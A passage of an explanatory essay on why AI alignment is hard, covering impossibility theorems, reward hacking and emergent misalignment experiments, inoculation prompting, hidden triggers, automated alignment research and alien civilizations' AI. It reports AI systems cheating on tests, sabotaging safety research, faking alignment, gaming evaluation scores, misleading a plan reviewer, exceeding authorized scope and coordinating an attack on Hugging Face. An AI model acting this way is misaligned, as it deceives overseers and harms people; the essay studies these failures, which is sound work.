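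Builders can avoid the problem by making an AI serve one person. Such an AI violates only the condition against dictatorship. That violation hardly matters if the AI is choosing the person's music, but much more if it is powerful enough to affect everyone else.

### Conflicts within one set of values

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, thought that Arrow's premises might not apply to AI systems. He considered other theorems more troubling, because they concern principles that a single person may hold. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), he describes several results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. The simplest combines four principles:

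- Quality: some population whose members all have excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for the same number of people to share a level slightly above the bottom.
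- Egalitarian dominance: between two populations of equal size, one whose members are all equally well off is better if they are all better off than anyone in the other.

These principles contradict one another. Suppose the population that satisfies the quality principle has a million people, each with a welfare of 100, and that lives with a welfare of 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raise everyone to 101 and add a billion people with a welfare of 1. By dominance addition, this is at least as good as the original population.
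2. Give all 1.001 billion people a welfare of 2 instead. If a billion is enough extra people, inequality aversion makes this at least as good as step 1.
3. Raise them all to 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better than step 2, and therefore better than the original population.
4. By the quality principle, the original population is at least as good as step 3, which contradicts the previous step.

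A utility function assigns each population a number, so its rankings can't be circular. An AI that ranks all populations by a utility function must therefore violate at least one of the four principles. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people doesn't help, because someone who holds all four principles will make circular choices when comparing these populations. No true goal G can match all of that person's judgements until they give one up.

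Some philosophers do give one up, for example by accepting that a large enough population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree about it. He also doubts that a formula could balance the competing aims. If a formula gave total and average welfare equal weight at a population of ten billion, and the population grew to ten trillion with the same average, the total would count 1,000 times as much as the average.

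He recommends letting the system be uncertain instead. It could rank some outcomes and treat others as incomparable, or assign a probability, such as 70%, that one is better than another. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must be uncertain. If the system is sure about the first three steps of the example, it can deduce that the population at step 3 is better than the original, so it can't be unsure about that comparison alone.

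Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could ask for supervision, do nothing, choose at random or keep searching for a clearly better option, though he admits that none of these is ideal. The contradiction arises only for a system that has to rank populations of very different sizes and kinds, which software that sorts email doesn't have to do. His example of a system that does is software that allocates medical resources, because its choices affect how long people live and how many children they have.

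### A fair process

People who disagree about what an AI should do may still agree on a fair way to decide. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that two popular alignment targets, human intentions and the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance to systems that serve many parties in many settings, and also lack the right kind of justification. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes, which they think would meet a standard of public justification.

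A process of this kind can produce a limited set of rules for a particular use, such as rules on what a medical assistant may tell a patient's relatives. It doesn't need to turn everyone's preferences into a complete ranking of outcomes, so Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply. The theorem may still apply if the participants vote on three or more versions of a rule.

Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming one correct system of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That can still be progress. For example, two children who both want the bigger piece of cake may accept that one cuts and the other chooses. Agreement is harder to reach when people dispute who should take part, or when a minority thinks the result is deeply wrong.

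Current methods may not provide a fair process. According to MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training on a written set of principles all fail to give an AI enough justification or political legitimacy to take sides when reasonable people disagree about morality. Their criticism concerns how developers now collect and use people's views, which developers could change.

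### Values that change

People's values also change over time. Großmann mentions gender, sexuality and acceptable speech as subjects on which many people now reject views that were once common. An AI that permanently adopted the values of one decade might therefore enforce rules that later generations reject.

An AI that updates its goal may influence the values it is supposed to follow, a problem Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, people who talk to AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them make decisions. A system that learned from their approval would then detect more support for its own authority, partly because it had helped create that support.

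Armstrong and Mindermann show how an AI could have a reason to change people deliberately. Suppose the best life it can give someone is worth 10 by that person's present values. It could instead give them a craving that is very easy to satisfy. The result would be worth 1,000 by the altered values but 9 by the present ones. If the AI gives a 1% probability to the view that the altered values are the ones that count, changing the person has an expected value of

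0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.9.

This is more than 10, so the AI would change them.

Even an AI that was certain about someone's values might have a reason to take control, because it could achieve more of what the person wants by overriding their decisions when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. A person who wanted to make their own choices, including some bad ones, would lose something if the AI took over, and a better description of their goal would account for that loss.

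Builders could try to distinguish growth from manipulation by accepting only changes in values that people would have approved of beforehand. This would exclude a craving that the person would have refused. But people sometimes come to appreciate a change they would have rejected, such as losing a prejudice, so the builders would also have to decide when a person's earlier disapproval should rule out a change.

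## Obstacles that come from tools, institutions and time

A programmer can change an agent's goal by editing its utility function if the agent has a separate one, but language models have no such part. Developers train them by rewarding some outputs more than others, and nobody can yet reliably tell from the trained weights what goal, if any, a model has acquired. Both difficulties come from the way AI is currently built, and another method might avoid them.

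*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources of reward: a reward model, another AI that acts as judge, and a program that checks the result, for example by running tests on code. Each turns a complicated judgement into a simple score, so very different outputs can get the same score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training may favour it. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

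A simplified score does harm only if bad outputs score as well as good ones and the model finds them during training, which depends on how developers write the tests and what the model tries. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", but their argument supports a weaker conclusion. The training method also affects what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

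### The same cheating under a different instruction

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the trained task emergent misalignment.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers added a statement to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but this no longer led to broader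 misalignment.

One explanation is that the statement changes what cheating implies about the model. A trainee locksmith learns to pick locks whether or not his instructor asked him to, but if he does it against the rules, he may also come to see himself as someone who breaks rules. The damage differs between the two versions of the training, even though the reward is an equally flawed proxy for the goal in both.

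The technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) on models trained to copy example answers. In one of their four settings, every example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. When they asked for such programs in the training prompts and left the request out afterwards, the model cheated less and solved more problems than it did when trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it also solved more problems than before training, even though it had trained only on cheating solutions.

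The wording of the instruction can matter a lot. In another setting, the training examples taught a model to agree with users about mathematics. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made it less sycophantic afterwards, but telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct was much less effective.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced Anthropic's main result with Llama 3.3, a public model with 70 billion parameters. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. They then scored the trained model on ten measures of misbehaviour elsewhere, including whether it would frame a human colleague for a financial violation.

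| Training | Misalignment score after learning to cheat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Prompt that calls cheating acceptable | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents that defend cheating, then ordinary prompt | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

In the third method, Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. After this training, its answers favored reward hacking, even when a questioner argued against it. But once the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on such documents.

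A different set of documents linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, and these did influence the model as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that this kind of training can add a new association but does not easily override an old one. They tested only one model and one training environment, probably with less text than large developers use.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with inoculation in advance. After later training on risky advice, one inoculated model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on questions like those in training and 17% of the time on other questions, compared with 49% and 41% without inoculation.

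### Triggers that ordinary tests miss

A model that passes the usual tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, but never when he said he was bored on a road trip.

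The same pattern appeared after training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code. A model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good examples behaved almost perfectly on standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time with the coding prompt.

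Inoculation prompts can become triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on facts that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without that instruction, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When tested with the instruction, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

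The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had learned from its own answers and 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often Anthropic's method leaves such triggers. They are still a practical example of the difficulty in Agarwal's trilemma, where a tester who doesn't know which inputs matter can miss the difference between a good system and a bad one.

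### Other models and environments

Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model more broadly misaligned. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the prompt described the possible cheats, all four models learned to use them under most training settings, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. With this prompt, misalignment in the worst cases averaged between 4% and 6.4% across the evaluations. The average reached 12.8% in a model that had learned about the cheats from synthetic documents instead, and 14.8% in one that had both the documents and the prompt. In most of these cases, much of the misalignment came from one test, about framing a colleague.

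Golechha and colleagues' results on inoculation seemed to contradict Anthropic's, because the prompt that asked for cheating had the highest average rate of misalignment. When a reader raised this in the discussion of their post, the person who replied agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

The training environment can reverse the effect of a model's size. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half of the users preferred replies that were bad for them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The experiment measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

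In one environment, the model acted as a life coach, and its prompt identified the users who were easily persuaded. Larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In another, the model was a general chatbot that had to infer from writing style which users wanted approval, and larger models exploited users more, with a correlation of +0.81. A developer who tried only the first environment might have concluded that larger models are safer. An AI simulated the users, and all the models were small by 2026 standards.

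### Automated repair

AI systems can now search for better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

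A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the fraction by which it closed the gap between the original model and a perfect one. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would score 20%, and a method that improved only one would score zero. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

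For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was partly luck.

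Some of the agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. This is pure regressional Goodhart, because the method's true value stays the same and any gain in score is noise. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

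In a further test, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this audit, so the score may overstate how close the two versions were.

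This approach requires a way to measure the failure, but some failures become known only when they happen. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organization METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

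### One attempt at a dangerous system

Developers can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users, but they couldn't retrain a system that had taken control and acted to keep it. Yudkowsky therefore argues that people must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to take over. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) links the term to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

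Critics answer that people can learn from earlier failures. Christiano expects experiments to teach a lot about alignment, and Carlsmith points out that people survive most failures and can study them. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems provide information, but he expects builders to reach the critical try with fragile methods, which he compares to sigmoids in the MIRI essay.

He returned to the subject in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. One of his defenders in the comments imagines asking Bob whether the two of them will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Bob replies that selling paintings brings in money, which is true but doesn't answer whether they will earn enough. Likewise, both sides agree that early experiments teach something but disagree about whether they will teach enough.

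Another commenter distinguishes a critical try from a deadline. If people spot an asteroid early, they can send a mission to deflect it, see what happens and send another. They have a deadline, and more time would allow more attempts. But if they rely on a shield close to the Earth, they can't see how it performs until the asteroid arrives, however early they build it. An AI able to take over is like the shield if people can find out what it would do with that ability only by running it.

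*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that the first critical try need not be the first use of a method. Engineers don't have to build the same bridge 100 times before they trust it, but they can test its materials under realistic loads. AI developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see whether it would, so they have to rely on simulations or on weaker systems.

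The argument therefore applies to any builder, human or not, who creates a system that could take control and prevent its own correction, unless the builder's defences always improve faster than the AI's abilities. It doesn't establish how likely the attempt is to fail, which depends partly on how many new problems appear at the critical step.

Suppose ten steps lead from harmless systems to the first dangerous one, and each step has an independent 20% chance of introducing a new alignment problem. A builder who takes all ten steps at once has an 89% chance of facing at least one new problem in the dangerous system. If the builder instead finds and fixes any problems before taking the next step, that chance falls to 20%, because only problems from the last step remain.

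Going slowly helps much less if most problems appear at the end, as Yudkowsky fears. If the first nine steps each have a 2% chance of revealing a problem and the last has an 80% chance, the hasty builder's risk is 83% and the careful builder's is 80%. Later systems may also bring new problems, so a builder who passes the first critical try could face more critical tries.

Warning signs make slow progress useful because builders can fix only the problems they notice. Sam Marks, another researcher who has replied to Yudkowsky, expects that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to respond. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator of the attack calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last. A more capable system might hide its intentions better. A model can also look harmless without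 intending to deceive, as the model trained on fish recipes did on standard questions.

Weaker AIs could help find and fix problems before the critical step. Chen and colleagues provide evidence that AIs can already do this for failures people know how to measure. They warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment research could then fall behind research on making AI more capable, where results are easier to obtain. A more determined automated researcher might also manipulate the evaluations people use to check its work.

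### Competition and pauses

Warning signs don't help if people find it too expensive to act on them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post says that before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, at least two people had independently calculated how that type of reactor could explode. The authorities considered a technical fix too expensive for such a risk. Instead, they wrote manuals telling operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control system didn't display a value that operators needed to do so.

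Competition gives AI companies a similar reason to avoid precautions that slow development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company without a lead may reason that if it stops alone, a less careful rival will build the dangerous system instead. Every company could reason this way, even if they would all prefer a general pause.

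Companies did pause some work later that year. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

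These pauses show that companies can stop despite competition. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and its pause didn't bind its rivals.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, but the other two require agreement from companies or governments that may not want to slow down.

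Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two". Chen and colleagues limited each search on a single failure to two days, so a year would allow more than 180 such searches in succession, and many more in parallel. A year would allow far fewer experiments on failures that take days or weeks to appear. Extra time wouldn't let builders repeat a critical try that failed, but it would let them approach that try in smaller steps. Smaller steps would reduce the risk much more if new problems appear evenly along the way than if most appear at the last step.

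## What would constrain an alien civilization's AI project

A species with only one AI project wouldn't have to worry that a rival would overtake it during a pause. Some researchers want to know which other obstacles such a species would face, and their interest comes from an idea about cooperation between distant civilizations. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposes that civilizations that can never meet might still cooperate if they reason alike, since each one's decision to help is evidence that the others will help too. To act on this, a civilization has to guess what distant agents value, and that depends partly on whether their AIs kept their makers' values.

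*Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* calls an AI misaligned if its values are very different from what the species that created it intended. By this definition, an AI that people would find horrifying could be perfectly aligned with the aliens who built it.

### Soares's guess

Soares is pessimistic about humans solving alignment but more hopeful about aliens. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), he guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so most solve their version of the problem. He admits that he doesn't have much of an argument for this, only a general sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard" and a suspicion that many species are smarter, more coherent or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. For example, he thinks a hive mind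 would probably find alignment easier because it wouldn't need to rush. He would be inclined to guess less than a third if humans, the only example we have, didn't seem so set on destroying themselves.

One reader thought this far too optimistic. He expected most species to fail their own version of the Cuban missile crisis or die out some other way, such as from a sterilizing virus. He added that since Soares expects AI to ruin humanity, Soares should also expect it to replace most other species. By that reasoning, we would be more likely to meet a paperclip maximizer built by ant-people than the ant-people themselves.

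The first part of this objection concerns how many species survive long enough to build AI, not what share of them then fail. If anything, a species that had survived several nuclear crises might be more careful than average. The second part is stronger. If misaligned AIs and surviving species spread equally well, we would be twice as likely to meet a species as an AI at a failure rate of one-third, and nine times as likely to meet an AI as a species at a failure rate of 90%. Soares can expect humans to fail and most aliens to succeed only if humans would fail because of something that many aliens lack.

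### A species whose members agree

If every member of a species ranked all outcomes in the same order, Arrow's theorem would not be an obstacle for the species' AI builders, because they could adopt the shared ranking.

Two ant colonies of the same species have the same instincts, but each wants food for itself, and they may fight over it. To agree in the relevant sense, they would have to care equally about both colonies.

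Agreement also doesn't make a set of values consistent. If every member of the species held all four of the principles about populations that Eckersley discusses, their shared values would contradict each other, and nobody would hold a rival view that might expose the contradiction.

A species like this may also be worse than humans at measuring what it wants. Averaging many reviewers' ratings reduces error for humans because different reviewers make different mistakes. But if the aliens agree because their brains are nearly identical, they probably make the same mistakes, and extra reviewers would add little.

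### A species that can read its own values

An alien species might have an organ that shows how much its members value whatever they are thinking about. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour fits a goal and its opposite equally well, but these aliens wouldn't have to rely on behaviour. If they could also connect the organ to an AI, and the organ scored every option correctly, the AI would optimize the true goal. The discrepancy ξ would always be zero, and none of the Goodhart failures could occur.

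This works only if the organ is accurate for every option the AI considers, including many that no member of the species has imagined. Evolution would have shaped the organ to judge a much narrower range. The human sense of taste has a similar limitation. Sweetness was a fairly good sign of nourishing food until chemists made sweeteners with almost no calories. An AI that searched for the highest reading on the organ might likewise find an option that scored well but lacked the benefit the organ evolved to detect. The aliens would then have to decide whether they valued the reading itself or only what it had stood for, and they couldn't answer that by taking another reading.

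The aliens would also need to understand the options well enough to judge them. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, even if it wanted to follow them. An ant that knew its own wants perfectly might ask for sugar and a dry nest. It would have no opinion about a building permit for the land above, even though the permit could decide whether the nest survived.

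### A species that designs minds

Human developers train AIs and then try to find out what goals the training has produced. Another species might write an AI's world model, utility function and search procedure as separate parts, so that it knew which goal it had installed. Its AIs wouldn't pick up new motives as a side effect of rewards, as Anthropic's models did when they learned to cheat on coding tasks. Estimates of how many possible networks are schemers wouldn't apply either, because the designers would set the goal directly. They could also avoid the theorems about arbitrary programs by using only designs they knew how to verify.

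The designers would still have to decide what to write in the utility function, and an AI that followed it exactly would pursue the wrong goal if they wrote the wrong one. If the AI kept learning after they switched it on, it might also discover that their concepts didn't match the world, as the agent that wanted phlogiston does in Taylor's argument.

It's hard to say how many species would build AI by training it rather than designing it. Training takes a great deal of computing power and some way to score behaviour, but it doesn't require a theory of how thinking works. Humans made useful language models without one. A species might design minds if it was unusually good at the science of thinking or had very little computing power. If several projects were competing, though, one that used training would probably finish first.

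Builders could also give up even more control and breed AIs in competition with one another, hoping that something like natural selection would produce values like their own. Soares expects this to achieve almost nothing, because he thinks AIs differ too much from living things and the builders would get many details of the environment wrong.

### A species with a single project

A lone project can stop whenever it finds a warning sign. Soares estimates that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years from us. If civilizations are generally that far apart, they would give each other little reason to hurry. A species that waited 1,000 years before spreading through space would lose at most 1,000 light-years of territory in the direction of its neighbours, even if they expanded at nearly the speed of light. That is a hundred-thousandth of a distance of 100 million light-years.

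An alien civilization with more time would still have only one attempt at the first system able to take over, and the extra time would help little if most new problems appeared at that last step.

Waiting also has risks. If other disasters, such as asteroids and plagues, had a 0.1% chance of destroying the species each year, they would have a 39% chance of doing so over 500 years. The species might then be safer if it waited only a few decades and then built an AI with a 20% chance of disaster, provided the AI could prevent the other disasters. A species without rival groups would probably face less risk from other disasters, however, because it would be less likely to fight a nuclear war.

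A single project may also overlook mistakes that a competitor would have noticed. It could set up separate teams to criticize its work, but they would be less independent if they all answered to the same leaders.

### A species that limits optimization

Some aliens might settle for good results and use only quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of ordinary options. Extremal Goodhart would then be much less dangerous.

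Regressional Goodhart would remain no matter how gently the aliens selected, and their AIs would be poor at finding anything exceptional. That may not matter to a species with modest wants, but it could be fatal to one whose survival depended on finding a rare cure.

A modest goal doesn't guarantee that an AI will limit its optimization. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 100 tools might keep building better instruments to check that it hadn't miscounted. The limit has to apply to how the AI searches as well as to how much it tries to produce.

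Everyone able to build a powerful AI would have to respect the limit. If a species had 20 independent projects and each had a 5% chance of breaking it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The limit is therefore easier to keep for a species that has only one project or can inspect every project.

### A species that copies its own minds

A species could also scan one of its members' brains and run the copy on a computer. Nobody would have to infer the copy's values or write them down, because it would start with the original's. Marklund and colleagues calculated how much information about a goal a safe proxy must contain, and a sufficiently accurate scan would carry over everything the original knew and felt about its values.

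The builders would have to choose whom to copy, and unless everyone had the same preferences, a powerful copy would give one member's wishes far too much weight. Some members might also be tempted to seize power, and their copies would be too. Tests of character would be noisy and subject to adversarial Goodhart, because dishonest volunteers would have a reason to prepare for them.

A copy that started out trustworthy might not stay that way. If it ran 1,000 times as fast as its makers, it would live through 1,000 years in one of theirs, and its values could change a great deal. Competition between copies could also change what the typical copy was like. If half of the copies were willing to give up everything but work, and these multiplied 10% faster than the others in each round of copying, they would make up about 99% of the population after 50 rounds, even if no copy's values had changed.

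If the copies then built something much more intelligent than themselves, they would face the alignment problem too. They would have more time to think about it, since a fast copy could do centuries of research in a year, but physical experiments would take as long as before.

### Premises and exceptions

A species can also escape an obstacle by luck. A comment on Soares's essay imagines aliens who want only for the universe to contain as much computing machinery as possible. Suppose they build an AI whose goal is to calculate π, and it fills the universe with computers to do so. This AI is aligned with them by accident, although the same AI would be a disaster for people. The orthogonality thesis still holds, but the aliens get what they want anyway.

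| Obstacle | Premise it rests on | Species that would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| No program can check every AI for harm | The checker has to judge arbitrary programs | One that builds only systems it can prove safe |
| Orthogonality: intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals | An agent's goal can vary while its skill stays the same | One that is happy with whatever its AIs happen to do |
| Regressional Goodhart | The builders choose by a measure that contains errors | One whose measurements are good enough to settle its choices |
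| Extremal Goodhart | A strong search reaches cases where the proxy fails | One that limits its searches, or whose proxies stay accurate at the extremes |
| Behaviour fits a goal and its opposite (Armstrong and Mindermann) | The observer has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations | One that can read its own values or already knows how its members plan |
| A safe goal may take a great deal of information (Marklund and colleagues) | The builders fix the goal in advance, and the value of one outcome reveals little about others | One that can correct its AIs in time, or whose values follow a simple pattern |
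| Arrow's theorem | Members may rank the options in any way, and only rankings count | One whose members agree, or can compare how strongly they feel |
| Contradictory principles about populations (Eckersley) | The builders hold all the principles and want a complete ranking | One that rejects a principle or leaves some populations unranked |
| Cheating in training leads to wider misbehaviour (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | The builders reward behaviour, and what a model learns on one task spreads to others | One that designs its minds |
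| A single attempt at a dangerous system | The system could take over and prevent its own correction | One that never builds such a system, or whose defences always stay ahead |
| Pressure to skip precautions | Several projects compete, and none can stop the others | One with a single project or an agreement that it can enforce |

### Inference from one civilization

Two species can face the same obstacle and fail at very different rates. Every species that builds bridges has to deal with gravity, but we can't infer from this what share of their bridges fall down. Similarly, every species may get only one attempt at a dangerous AI, but a species that stops to fix problems along the way is probably less likely to fail than one that rushes.

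Humans are the only technological species we have observed, and we don't yet know how our own AI project will turn out. Even if we did, we could infer little from one result about how often other civilizations fail. Suppose a distant observer starts by regarding every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees humans fail. The observer should expect a failure rate of about 67%, but should still give a 5% probability to a rate below 22%.

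A success would be harder for us to interpret. If failure kills everyone, any civilization that looks back on its own attempt will see a success, even if only one in 1,000 survives.

Estimates for humans are also unstable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked with Kwa on the proof about KL penalties, left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. The article's own conclusion is less confident, as its title suggests. If experts can revise their estimates this much for the only species whose AI they can study, a figure for alien species deserves little weight.

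We can't infer a failure rate from the absence of visible aliens either. Soares points out that agents with a wide variety of goals would want to expand, since they could use the extra resources. A misaligned AI should therefore be about as noticeable as the species it replaced. This makes the absence of visible aliens better evidence that advanced civilizations are rare or far away than that their AIs killed them.

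A future civilization might collect a larger sample by simulating evolution on many planets and watching the inhabitants develop AI. A reader of Soares's essay suggested such simulations as a way to meet aliens in an otherwise empty universe. But a civilization would probably need very advanced AI to run them, so the results would come too late to help it decide how to build that AI. The results would also depend on its assumptions about how life begins and develops.

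### Features that evolution may make common

Many alien species may share our contingent obstacles because they evolved in similar ways. Natural selection favours individuals who compete successfully for food and mates, and individuals with different genes have partly different interests. A species with this history will often have rival groups, which may start rival AI projects. Training an AI by trial and error also requires less understanding than designing one, so it may be the usual way to make a first AI.

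Even if nearly all species had rival projects and trained their AIs, these would still be contingent facts. Most cars burned petrol throughout the twentieth century, for example, although electric cars already existed when it began. Knowing how common a feature is helps a builder predict what to expect, but to remove an obstacle the builder needs to know whether the feature can be changed.

Evolution may also make some helpful traits common. Developing computers takes many people and knowledge accumulated over several generations, so a species that can build them is probably better than most at cooperating. Soares suggests that humans came to care about strangers because three circumstances coincided: our ancestors' success depended on more than their close relatives, they weren't clever enough to calculate what each favour was worth to them, and too little time passed for natural selection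 to narrow their sympathies again. He doesn't know how often this combination occurs elsewhere.

Competition can end before a species builds AI. One government might rule the whole planet, or several might make an agreement and enforce it. Defence might become so much easier than attack that a group could safely fall behind its neighbours. Knowing that a species evolved through competition therefore isn't enough to predict how many AI projects it will have.

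Oesterheld suggests studying biological and cultural evolution to work out what distant agents value, though he claims only that this can provide at least weak evidence. This approach is most informative about agents that evolved and AIs that kept their makers' values. If an AI acquired other values by accident, its makers' evolution tells us much less about those values, and how they trained or designed it matters more.
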